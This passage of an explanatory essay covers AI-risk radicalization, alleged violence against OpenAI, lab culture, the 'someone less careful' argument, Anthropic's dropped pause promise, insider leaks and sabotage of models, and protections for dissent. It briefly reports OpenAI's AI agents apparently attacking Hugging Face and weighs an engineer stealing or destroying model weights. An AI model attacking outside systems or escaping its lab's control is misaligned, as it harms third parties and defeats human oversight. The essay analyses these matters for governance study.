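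Marginalization explains some members' involvement better than others'. Bauckholt had won medals in international programming contests and worked as a trader in New York, but quit and reportedly cut off old friends in 2023. Being poor, rejected by one's family or transgender can explain why someone values a group that accepts them, but nearly everyone in those situations lives peacefully. Many rationalists likewise find unusual decision theories convincing and never hurt anyone.

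A person familiar with the group gave Brennan what may be the most useful explanation. When every act seems to affect the fate of the world, he said, small things start to look very big, and big things no longer look much bigger. A gunfight with the police then feels no more extraordinary than an argument about who washed the dishes. If he is right, the beliefs made it harder for people quarrelling over rent and family to see that they could stop, though they didn't cause the quarrels.

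### The attack on Sam Altman's home

The alleged attack on OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in April 2026 was much more directly connected with AI. *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, 2026) alleges that Daniel Moreno-Gama, aged 20, travelled from Texas to San Francisco to kill Altman. On 10 April, Moreno-Gama allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home and then went to OpenAI's headquarters, where he struck the glass doors with a chair and said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Nobody was injured.

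Police found Moreno-Gama with kerosene, a lighter and a document titled "Your Last Warning". Prosecutors say he used it to call for the killing of AI companies' chief executives and investors, list names and addresses, admit the attempt on Altman's life and ask others to join in. He emailed a version to his former college the same day.

He has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder. His public defender called the case a "property crime, at best" and accused prosecutors of exploiting a vulnerable young man's illness. The district attorney said it was a targeted attack (PBS, *Attorney says suspect in attack on OpenAI CEO's home*). By July, the defence was saying he had been in acute psychosis (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026). A judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August.

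The two sides' explanations are compatible. A psychotic person can still plan a journey and write a manifesto. His illness may explain why he felt so certain, and the public argument about AI may explain whom he chose to attack. The alleged plan made little sense even by its own aims, because OpenAI would have appointed another chief executive and its rivals would have kept developing AI.

AI safety groups quickly condemned the attack. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, said that violence and intimidation had no place in the debate. PauseAI, which wants to halt development of the most powerful systems, said that Moreno-Gama had no role in the organization but had joined its online forum about two years earlier. He posted about 34 messages there, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's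 home* (2026). None explicitly called for violence, though one was flagged as "ambiguous".

Condemnations are easy to issue, and these groups had an obvious interest in distancing themselves from him, so PauseAI's account of his messages is more informative. He posted fewer than two a month on average, and only one stood out, so a moderator would have had very little reason to expect an attack. Yudkowsky had responded similarly to violence by a former admirer, Snyder, the year before. He refused to read an open letter that Snyder dictated to him from jail, because he thought an audience shouldn't be a reward for crime.

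Ordinary employees have faced threats too. In November 2025 OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay inside their offices after receiving information that a man formerly associated with the protest group Stop AI had expressed interest in harming them. An outsider who decides to use force can usually reach only people and buildings, while someone like the engineer can try to stop a model by destroying its weights.

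### Extinction, jobs and Kaczynski

Some people who attack AI companies fear losing their jobs rather than human extinction, and others are angry about a data center that makes noise near their homes or raises their electricity bills. These grievances can also lead to violence. The Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machines from 1811 onwards to defend their wages, and some of them murdered a mill owner in 1812.

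A company or government can offer such people something they want, such as compensation, a new job or a different site for the data center. Money won't satisfy someone who believes that AI will kill everyone, though good evidence that the systems are safe might change her mind. Moreno-Gama seems to be the second kind of opponent. When prosecutors announced the charges, they didn't explain why he opposed AI, but he had joined PauseAI's forum, and Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026) calls him an "AI doomer".

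Theodore Kaczynski, the former mathematics professor known as the Unabomber, killed three people and injured 23 between 1978 and 1995 with bombs that he mailed or planted. He lived alone in a cabin in Montana for most of that time. His victims included a computer shop owner and several academics. He argued in a manifesto that industrial society robs people of freedom and of the satisfaction of providing for themselves. Safer technology wouldn't have satisfied him, because he objected even to technology that worked as its makers intended.

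His reasoning still resembles the argument from enormous stakes. He accepted that the collapse of industrial society would cause great suffering, but thought it was better to bring it on soon because a later collapse would be worse. He also wrote that he had to kill people to get the public's attention. In 1995 *The Washington Post* printed the manifesto after he offered to stop killing if a major newspaper published it. His brother recognized the style and went to the FBI.

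As with Moreno-Gama, people disagreed about whether Kaczynski acted out of conviction or mental illness. A court-appointed psychiatrist provisionally diagnosed him with paranoid schizophrenia, but he refused to let his lawyers present him as mentally ill, and he pleaded guilty in 1998. He had planned his attacks patiently for 17 years, so a disorder, if he had one, did not stop him from reasoning about means and ends.

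### Are these communities unusually violent?

One of Brennan's interviewees suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people, "just more interestingly dysfunctional". Workplace abuse and murder happen everywhere, but reporters are more likely to write about them when the people involved have a strange philosophy.

We don't know whether rationalists kill more often than other Americans, partly because we don't know how many rationalists there are. About five in every 100,000 Americans die by homicide each year, so a group of 10,000 average Americans would commit roughly five killings in a decade. Prosecutors or police attribute four of the six deaths to members of the Zizian group. Four killings in a decade is about average for 10,000 rationalists, four times the average for 2,000, and less than a sixth of the average if we also count 50,000 effective altruists and LessWrong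 readers. Nobody has a reliable list of members, and people disagree about who belongs. The Zizians had broken with the community's main institutions years before the first death, and it's hard to say whether 34 messages on a forum make someone part of the AI safety movement.

The average American is also the wrong comparison, because educated programmers commit far fewer murders than the population as a whole. Even four killings among 10,000 of them would be surprising. But all four involve one small circle of friends, and may reflect that circle more than the thousands of people who read the same blog posts. A fair test would compare rationalists with other young, educated and intensely committed communities, such as animal rights activists, and include the harmless groups in each. Nobody has made this comparison, so there is no good base rate.

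Brennan's advice, which doesn't depend on the answer, is to keep work, housing and therapy separate, have friends outside the community, and be suspicious of long arguments that it's all right to hurt someone. Brennan also asks people to stay in touch with friends whose group seems to be going wrong, and to talk with them normally without making them defend the group. CFAR had good reason to stop inviting LaSota, whose behaviour worried its staff, but friends outside the group can stay in touch with someone even after an organization closes its events to her.

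## Which of these conditions exist inside AI labs

As far as the public record shows, none of the people accused of violence over AI worked at a frontier lab. The engineer works at one, so it matters whether her workplace resembles the groups that became radicalized.

Most of the evidence comes from journalists, former employees and executives describing their own companies, and most of it concerns Anthropic and OpenAI. Outsiders know much less about life inside Google DeepMind, and even less about xAI, Meta and the Chinese labs.

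### Stakes and mission

The journalist Jasmine Sun (2026) wrote in *The A.I. Fear Keeping Silicon Valley Up at Night* that most of the people she knows in the AI industry think "the median person is screwed". She based the essay on more than 50 interviews with researchers, economists and policy specialists, according to her *notes on AI, labor, and China*. She has also had long off-the-record conversations with researchers at frontier labs, both friends and strangers.

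Sun told 80,000 Hours in June 2026 that it is not uncommon for these researchers to put the chance that AI kills everybody at about 10 percent. When she asked why they were building it, they most commonly answered that success would end disease and make everyone better off. Many also thought somebody would build it whatever they did.

These conversations are probably the best recent evidence about what lab researchers believe. But Sun did not choose the people at random, nobody can check what they said, and she gives no figures for individual companies.

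Sun also met a few influential people in AI who didn't much mind whether humans stay in charge. One told her he worried that "the monkeys", meaning humans, still would be. She doesn't think this view is common inside the labs. An employee who held it might want to protect a model from its owners, but she doesn't describe anyone planning to do so.

The strongest claims about a shared mission concern Anthropic. The Information reports that some researchers, whom it does not name, describe Anthropic's staff as "cultish", but the practices behind that opinion are fairly ordinary. Executives often speak publicly about the dangers of AI, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, regularly speaks to the whole company. Applicants have an interview focused on ethics, and a recruiter told one engineer that few get through it unscathed. Recruiters also ask former colleagues and friends of many applicants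 about the applicants' character.

Amodei describes the same culture as candid. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei spends 40% of his time on culture* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he speaks to the staff for an hour every two weeks from a three- or four-page document. The meeting is called a "Dario Vision Quest", a name he says he resisted. He answers questions, admits problems and avoids the defensive language companies use in public. He also says everyone at Anthropic has faith that everyone else is there "for the right reason".

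A leader who takes questions every two weeks gives people a chance to object, which Asahara and Dill did not do. But people who trust one another's motives may check one another's reasoning less carefully. Neither account describes what happens to an employee who tells Amodei in front of everyone that he is wrong.

Google DeepMind had a grand mission before either of its rivals existed. Sun, drawing on a biography of co-founder Demis Hassabis, says the founders struggled to raise money in 2010 because they wanted to build superintelligence and had no business plan. DeepMind is now part of a very large company, and there is little public evidence about how many of DeepMind's staff still share the founders' aim.

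### Secrecy and social circles

Lewis-Kraus reports in *What Is Claude?* that Anthropic's headquarters has no sign outside and that visitors may enter only two of its ten floors. Guards escorted him even to the bathroom, and a notice at the exit reminds employees to hide their badges. He thinks the precautions are probably justified, since people sometimes lurk outside with long camera lenses.

Secrecy toward outsiders is normal for a company with valuable information. Secrecy between colleagues, which did much harm in Aum and Leverage, would be more worrying. Amodei says he is "unfiltered" with his staff, and Anthropic shares the full version of its risk reports with employees who have regular clearance. This is reassuring, although the need for clearance implies that some material is restricted further.

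Secrecy at OpenAI affects what researchers can tell the public. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, a former employee said that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff went through papers looking for anything unflattering. People avoided projects they didn't expect to be able to publish. The article also describes a much lower bar for claims about how good AI will be than for claims about its downsides. Google DeepMind also tightened its publication rules from around 2022. If labs publish only encouraging results, outside critics lack evidence, and employees can easily conclude that the critics don't understand.

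Work and private life overlap a great deal among AI safety researchers. Transformer says it would be hard to find one in the Bay Area without close friends, colleagues and lovers in their own office or at a frontier lab. Some only live with, date and talk online to people from the same circles. The article notes that academics often date each other too. It is about safety researchers, who are a minority of lab employees. Other employees, such as a programmer who works on billing at OpenAI, may have quite different friends.

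The most detailed academic account of this community is *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024). They examined the community's web forums, career advice, forecasts, research papers and prize competitions, and argue that these produce both a community and a body of knowledge, each supporting the other. In their example, a computer science student joins a reading group, finds the forums, chooses a career on their advice, takes a job building language models and spends her evenings reading papers from the same forums. By then, most of what she knows about the danger of AI comes from people who already agree about it, and these are the conditions for group polarization. But Ahmed and colleagues studied the wider community, not the labs as workplaces, so their paper doesn't show how many lab employees arrived by this route.

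Sun says many researchers she knows in San Francisco look forward to a life of leisure on a government income. Most other Americans tell pollsters they want to work. Such circles can miss this difference because their members seldom meet outsiders, even if they don't despise them.

### Deadlines, shares and status

Expecting a catastrophe soon may be realistic, but it removes one of the usual ways of catching mistakes, which is waiting for a second opinion. Holden Karnofsky, the critic of maximization, has worked at Anthropic full-time since January 2025. He writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company's leadership thinks there is a reasonable chance of much more dangerous capabilities within two years. The head of the safety organization Apollo Research told Transformer that his colleagues don't wait for peer review because even the fastest conferences take about three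 months to publish a paper, which he compared to three years outside AI.

Money also draws people to the labs. Sun has met many young workers who joined one because they feared that anyone without shares in an AI company would end up in a "permanent underclass". The phrase is partly a joke, but a friend of Sun's saw about half of the doctoral students in her group at Berkeley decide to finish early and go to the labs. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in 2026, and in June the company filed confidentially to sell shares to the public.

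The fear of losing shares can also keep people quiet. Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit documents to take back shares that departing employees had already earned if they refused to promise not to criticize the company. After the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed this, Altman apologized, said OpenAI had never taken anyone's shares, and dropped the threat. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, had refused to sign even though he expected to lose about 85 percent of his family's wealth.

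Money reduces some dangers and increases others. An engineer with several million dollars in shares has a strong reason not to steal the model weights. But the shares also give her and all her colleagues a reason to believe that the company should carry on, which makes it more likely that the whole lab will persuade itself to break a promise.

Status works in a similar way. Sun thinks that an executive may pretend to care about safety because the best researchers care about it and labs can't recruit them otherwise. If she is right, labs use some of their moral language to appeal to their own staff.

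### "If we don't build it, someone less careful will"

The belief that somebody will build the technology anyway is the most important idea in Sun's interviews, because it allows people to think that AI may kill everyone and still go to work on it. The full argument runs roughly like this:

1. Someone will build extremely powerful AI soon, whether or not we do.
2. The companies at the frontier will have a large influence on how safe it is.
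3. We are more careful than the companies that would take our place.
4. By taking part, we don't make the race much more dangerous.
5. So we should build it, and stay at the frontier.

Premise 1 may be true without settling much, because it also matters when the technology arrives. Sun says that labs offer some researchers packages worth $100 million because so few people can do the work. If skill is that scarce, a lab that stopped might delay everyone, provided its researchers didn't join a rival. Karnofsky replies that several companies are close behind, and that some would see a rival's pause as an opportunity.

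Every lab can believe premise 3 about itself. OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 partly because they didn't trust Google to control such a powerful technology. Several of OpenAI's senior staff left and founded Anthropic in 2021 because they wanted more emphasis on safety. Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI, presented xAI in 2023 as a better alternative to both OpenAI and Google. These labs can't all be the most careful, though one of them may be. Anthropic can point out that it was the first to publish a detailed safety framework and that 11 other companies followed. But a lab's confidence in premise 3 is weak evidence for it, since its rivals are equally confident.

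People often forget premise 4, and the argument fails without it. Suppose that a careless lab has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins the race, and a careful lab has a 10 percent chance. If only careless labs compete, the risk is 20 percent. If a careful lab joins and has a one in four chance of winning, the risk falls to 17.5 percent. But if the extra competition makes every lab hurry and raises each one's risk by a fifth, to 24 and 12 percent, the total risk is 21 percent. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but they show that a lab can be more careful than its rivals and still increase the risk by joining.

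The argument can justify a good deal of caution, since a lab that wants to be the careful one has a reason to test its models thoroughly, publish the results and ask for regulation. But it can also justify breaking promises, because its conclusion is that the lab must stay at the frontier, and any promise that would slow the lab down conflicts with that. A promise to stop when AI becomes dangerous is especially fragile, because by the same reasoning that is when it matters most that the careful lab doesn't fall behind.

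Each broken promise also weakens premise 3, because a lab that abandons its safety rules whenever a rival has weaker ones will end up about as careful as the rival.

### OpenAI's board removes Sam Altman

In 2023 a nonprofit controlled OpenAI, and the nonprofit's directors had a duty to its mission of benefiting humanity, not to investors. On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors removed Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They gave the staff almost no further explanation.

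Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him. By Monday, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. One of them was Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted to remove Altman three days earlier and now said he regretted it. Within five days OpenAI had agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him lost their seats.

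Helen Toner, one of those three, later said that Altman had repeatedly misled the board. She said that the directors learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter and that Altman gave them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Sutskever testified in 2025 that he had written a 52-page memo for the board accusing Altman of a pattern of lying.

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024, but not the full report. The firm found that trust had broken down and that the directors had acted within their powers, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It also found that the decision to remove him did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

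In their letter, the employees complained that the directors had told managers that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". This was defensible as a statement about a charity's duties, but it understandably alarmed people who worked there. Many were also about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Some may have signed out of loyalty to Altman, some to protect their money, and some because everyone around them was signing. We can't tell from the signatures alone which motive mattered most.

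Both Toner and the law firm describe a dispute about trust, and the directors used a power they lawfully had, so the episode is poor evidence for the common description of it as a revolt by believers in AI doom. It is better evidence of what happens when a whole lab disagrees with the body that is supposed to restrain it. The board existed so that it could overrule the company for the sake of the mission, but when it tried, staff, managers and the main investor all opposed it, and it held out for less than a week. Almost everyone involved could claim to be defending the mission, because a goal as broad as benefiting humanity doesn't determine who should run the company.

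### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic set out the safeguards it would need before its models reached certain levels of capability. It publicly promised not to build or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable, and to pause if they weren't ready.

An exception at first covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the second version widened it to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level without equivalent safeguards.

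On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped the commitment to pause. Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons: its tests can't show clearly whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, governments have shown little interest in strict rules, and one company alone may be unable to meet the highest security standards. It kept its existing safeguards and promised to publish a risk assessment every three to six months, along with a list of safety goals that it calls public but non-binding. According to Futurism, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping training "wouldn't actually help anyone". The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no company can slow down alone without regulation, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

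Karnofsky, who led the change, thinks the old commitment was doing harm. Admitting that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to stop, so he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that it hadn't. He doesn't believe the company made unreasonable judgments. He says a voluntary pause was never a main aim of such policies, but he accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving people the impression that it had bound itself.

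Critics replied to Karnofsky under the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. One wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company and that he should hold the company to it. Another called the change "the breaking of a meaningful promise" on which people had based career decisions. Karnofsky answered that he had seen few specific examples. A third commenter complained that hardly anyone was mentioning money. Amodei stands to become a billionaire, and so does Karnofsky through his marriage to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

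Outside specialists were less hostile. Williams and Freund, who study AI governance, disliked the change at first but came to think it was better than leaving in place a promise that Anthropic probably wouldn't have honoured. They still worry that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and that Anthropic is evaluating itself. Chris Painter of the evaluation group METR said the company seemed to be moving into "triage mode" because safety methods were not keeping pace with capabilities (quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026)).

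Because of the exception, Anthropic probably didn't break the letter of the policy. But whether it broke a promise also depends on what it knowingly let other people believe, and by Karnofsky's own account many people believed that Anthropic would stop. Anthropic changed course openly and gave its reasons, which makes the case very different from FTX, where customers had no idea what was happening to their money. Even so, this is an example of the "someone less careful" argument, because Anthropic withdrew the commitment before it had to obey it, mainly because of what its competitors would do.

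### Evidence against alarm

Frontier labs differ from the dangerous groups in several ways, including size. Anthropic had about 2,500 employees in June 2026, while about a dozen insiders carried out Aum's attacks. So many people would find it hard to keep a murder secret, or even to all hold the same opinion. Sun's researchers included libertarians, left-wingers and people with no interest in politics, and they also disagreed about AI.

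Leaving is also easy. Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic the same month. California doesn't enforce most agreements that stop people from working for a competitor. But *Business Insider* reported in 2025 that some Google DeepMind staff in Britain had to wait up to a year before joining one. The drawback of easy exit is that if the people who worry most about a lab keep leaving it, those who remain will worry less, as in Yudkowsky's evaporative cooling.

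Employees also disagree with their companies in public. In May 2024, about 200 people at Google DeepMind signed a letter asking the company to end its military contracts. In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for the right to warn the public about risks. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names, which shows that they were willing to dissent but afraid to be identified. In September, more than 100 current and former employees of the leading labs urged California's governor to sign a safety bill that OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed.

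### Insiders who leaked, copied or sabotaged

The most direct evidence would be a confirmed case of a lab employee who did what the engineer is considering. Several insiders are publicly known to have leaked or interfered with AI work, but their cases look rather different from the engineer's.

| Case | What happened | Motive |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2022 | Blake Lemoine published his conversations with a chatbot, and Google dismissed him | He believed it was conscious |
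| Google, 2022–23 | Linwei Ding copied confidential files about AI chips and data centres | To benefit himself and companies in China; a jury convicted him in January 2026 |
| Meta, 2023 | Someone posted the weights of LLaMA, which Meta had shared with approved researchers | Unknown, as is the person's identity |
| Mistral, 2024 | An employee of a customer posted the weights of an early model | Enthusiasm, according to Mistral's chief executive |
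| ByteDance, 2024 | An intern interfered with the training of a model | Reportedly a grievance about computing resources |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Leopold Aschenbrenner shared a document with outside researchers, and OpenAI dismissed him | He says he wanted comments on safety and had removed anything sensitive |

None of these is a confirmed case of an insider copying, leaking or sabotaging a model for moral reasons. Lemoine comes closest, because he knowingly broke Google's rules for the sake of the model. But he released conversations under his own name, and anyone could read and judge them. The people who did damage a model or release its weights seem to have had more ordinary motives, in the cases where their motives are known.

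Six well-known cases can't show how often such things happen. A lab that catches an employee copying weights may prefer to fire her quietly, and an employee who succeeds may never be discovered. Good security doesn't fully explain the lack of a clear example of an engineer taking a model to save the world, because some engineers at Anthropic could probably have taken one. Karnofsky writes that Anthropic could not realistically have made its weights safe from skilled employees with authorized access in the time it had.

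## Protecting dissent and letting outsiders check

If a lab can't fully stop a skilled employee from taking its model weights, it matters a great deal whether she wants to. The lab can make her less likely to want to by giving her a way to object that might change its plans. Open disagreement can also keep the lab's leaders from talking themselves into breaking a promise, especially if outsiders can see what they are doing.

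### Real dissenters and appointed ones

Like-minded people mostly hear arguments for what they already believe, and a dissenter can supply the arguments against it. Real dissenters can be awkward to work with, so organizations often appoint a devil's advocate instead, someone whose job is to argue against the group's plan. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested whether a devil's advocate works as well as a real dissenter.

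Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018) describes one of her experiments, in which people considered how much compensation to award in a legal case. Each participant learned that two others shared their view that the award should be low. In some versions, another person wanted it to be high. Participants either believed that this was his real opinion or knew that the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate. The researchers had written his arguments in advance, so they were identical either way.

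Participants then wrote down their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a devil's advocate mostly came up with more support for their own view, while those who had faced a real dissenter thought more about both sides. Since the arguments were the same, the difference must have come from whether participants thought somebody believed those arguments.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, counted and rated the solutions that groups proposed, and varied whether the group knew the devil's advocate's own opinion. Groups with a real dissenter did better than groups with any kind of devil's advocate. In a German experiment with 201 employees and managers, groups of three tended to look for information that supported the option they already preferred, and real disagreement among members reduced this tendency more than appointing a critic did.

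Appointed critics can still be useful. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro had 25 groups work on a complicated planning problem. Groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions than groups that debated two opposing plans, but took longer. Because the study compared two formal methods, it doesn't show how either compares with real disagreement.

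All these experiments gave people a short task, usually with little at stake. If the results carry over to AI labs, a lab that wants someone to challenge a release should pick an employee who actually opposes it. Such employees may be scarce, because those most worried about a lab are the most likely to leave it.

### Speaking up in cockpits and hospitals

Disagreement does no good if people keep it to themselves. In December 1978, a United Airlines plane circled near Portland, Oregon, while the captain dealt with a landing gear problem. The other two men in the cockpit knew fuel was running low and mentioned it, but not forcefully enough. The plane ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people. Airlines responded to this and similar accidents with crew resource management, which trains junior crew to state their concerns plainly and captains to ask for them.

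Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 studies of this training in 2001. Crews liked it and usually worked together better in simulators afterwards. But the reviewers couldn't establish that it prevented crashes, because crashes are rare and aircraft and warning systems were improving at the same time.

Hospitals offer better evidence because deaths are common enough there to compare. In 2010 Julia Neily and colleagues compared American veterans' hospitals that had trained their surgical teams with others that hadn't yet. Deaths after surgery fell by 18 percent in the 74 trained hospitals and by 7 percent in the 34 others. But the study wasn't randomised, and the programme also introduced checklists and briefings, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from people speaking up.

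Training individuals to be braver may not be enough. Daniel Raemer and colleagues randomly assigned practising anaesthetists to take a workshop on speaking up either before or after a simulated operation in which colleagues made questionable decisions. Those who had already taken the workshop were no more likely to object. Changing the whole team's routine may help more, for example by having the surgeon ask everyone for concerns before the first cut.

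Managers can also easily misread silence. In the 1990s Amy Edmondson expected well-led hospital nursing teams to make fewer mistakes with medicines, but found that they reported more. She attributed this to nurses on those teams feeling safe enough to admit mistakes. So if a lab's staff never report a safety problem, it may be because they are afraid to, rather than because the models are safe.

### How warnings became routine before Challenger

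Employees may also report a problem so often that it stops seeming like one. The space shuttle's booster rockets had joints sealed with rubber rings, which hot gas was never supposed to reach. From 1981 on, engineers found that gas had damaged the rings on some flights. Each time, they studied the damage, found a reason to think it tolerable, and approved the next flight. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. On her account, engineers and managers were mostly following their procedures, and the damage came to seem normal because it had not yet caused a disaster.

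On the evening before Challenger's launch in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised NASA not to launch below 53°F, the coldest temperature at which a shuttle had flown. NASA managers objected strongly. A senior Thiokol executive then told the company's head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and Thiokol withdrew its advice. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch the next morning, killing all seven astronauts.

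The engineers were right, but they hadn't had time to make their case well. They concentrated on flights with damaged rings, which included warm ones, so cold didn't look especially dangerous. A presidential commission later included the flights without damage and found that rings had been damaged on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. A dissenter therefore needs time and access to data as well as permission to speak. The engineer would need the same if she had one evening to argue against releasing a model.

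Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, draw lessons for AI from such disasters. They point out that Thiokol's engineers were allowed to object, but no one was required to act on their objection. They recommend that an organization decide beforehand which warnings will make it stop, instead of arguing about each one when a deadline is near.

Their example is the "error budget" that large internet companies use. If a company promises that a service will work 99.9 percent of the time, the service can be down for about 43 minutes in 30 days. Once it has been down that long, engineers can delay new features until it is reliable again. Executives can usually overrule them, but the process is deliberately burdensome and includes a written review afterwards.

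Anthropic's promise to pause was a similar commitment, and Karnofsky felt pressure to conclude that a model hadn't crossed the threshold. Kroll and colleagues describe how Silicon Valley Bank gave in to this kind of pressure. An internal test showed that rising interest rates could hurt the bank badly, so its risk department changed an assumption in the model behind the test. About two and a half years later, rising rates helped bring down the bank. A threshold is therefore safer if the person who decides whether the company has crossed it has nothing to lose by saying yes.

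### Why a lab can't install a safety culture

A safety culture consists of shared habits that make it normal to report danger and to stop work because of it. Kroll and colleagues warn against treating it like an operating system that managers can install. A lab can easily copy the visible practices of a safer industry, such as the premortem, a meeting in which a team imagines that its project has failed and explains why. But if people who delay a release are passed over for promotion, employees will learn not to raise serious problems in the premortem.

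This warning is sensible but hard to test, because people can blame the culture whenever a practice fails. Much of the evidence also comes from disasters, so we can't tell from it how many organizations rushed and ignored warnings without a disaster following. Kroll and colleagues dismiss fears about extinction from future AI as a distraction from present harms, so they would probably think the engineer is worried about the wrong thing, but their advice on how a company should treat her warning still applies.

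OpenAI's dismissal of the researchers Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni around the beginning of October 2026 shows how difficult this is in practice. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that members of the fired group had been involved in investigating an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

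Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) summarizes the dispute. OpenAI reportedly accused the researchers of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organization. They denied mishandling anything, and wrote in an open letter that how OpenAI had talked about their dismissal had left former colleagues "afraid to speak". OpenAI replied that they had committed a "significant breach of trust" and that it hadn't fired them for raising safety concerns.

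Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the evidence. A company must be able to dismiss people who leak secrets, but even a justified dismissal can silence others if they can't see what the person did wrong. An independent investigator could help by publishing whether the three had broken a clear rule that OpenAI also enforced against people who weren't critics.

### Whistleblower laws

Whistleblower laws protect people who take evidence to someone with the authority to check it. In the United States, ordinary whistleblower laws mostly cover reports that a company has broken the law. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains why this does little for many lab employees, who fear dangers that aren't yet illegal. Newer rules and proposals are meant to cover reports of these dangers too.

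| Rules | Whom they protect | What people can report | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | In force since January 2026 |
| The EU whistleblower directive | Employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants, among others | Breaches of many EU laws, including the AI Act | Applies to the AI Act from August 2026 |
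| The proposed US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law, and serious dangers to the public even if no law forbids them | Introduced in May 2025 and not yet law in August 2026 |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It also requires the largest developers to set up an internal channel for anonymous reports and to send monthly updates to anyone who makes one.

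*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticizes late amendments to SB 53 that narrowed whom it protects. An engineer who trains models but doesn't manage their risks as part of her job might notice a danger before the safety team does and still not be protected. She would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers her only if she reasonably believes that the lab has broken a law.

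European law gives whistleblowers more protection. A company with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel and normally has three months to tell a whistleblower what it has done about her report. She can also go directly to the authorities, and in some circumstances to the press, for example if the public is in imminent danger. But these rules will do little for an engineer in San Francisco whose American employer fires her for reporting a concern.

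Retaliation is hard to prove under any law. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a risky product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies. European law makes such cases easier to win, because once an employee shows that she blew the whistle and then suffered harm, the employer must prove that it acted for another reason.

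Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Republican senators blocked attempts in September to pass two AI safety bills quickly. For now, many American employees depend partly on what their own company promises. In 2024, OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns, and Anthropic promised its staff an anonymous way to report breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy and said it wouldn't use non-disparagement agreements to discourage them from raising safety concerns publicly. Such promises are useful, but a company can revise them, and it usually investigates the complaints itself.

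### Do internal hotlines work?

The largest study of internal hotlines, by the accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch, covers more than 900 American public companies. It found that companies whose employees made more internal reports later faced fewer lawsuits and paid less to settle them. Companies with a high number of reports paid about 20 percent less in settlements than companies with an average number. As with Edmondson's nurses, more reports seemed to be a good sign.

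This doesn't prove that the hotlines prevented lawsuits. A company with honest managers may get more reports because people trust it, and fewer lawsuits because it breaks fewer laws. The reports also mostly concerned ordinary misconduct, such as harassment and theft, which managers can investigate more easily than a claim that a future model will deceive its makers.

A hotline can also expose the people who use it to retaliation. To meet sales targets, employees at the American bank Wells Fargo opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. Several former employees said the bank fired them after they reported this to its ethics hotline. Anyone who saw that happen would have had good reason to call a journalist instead.

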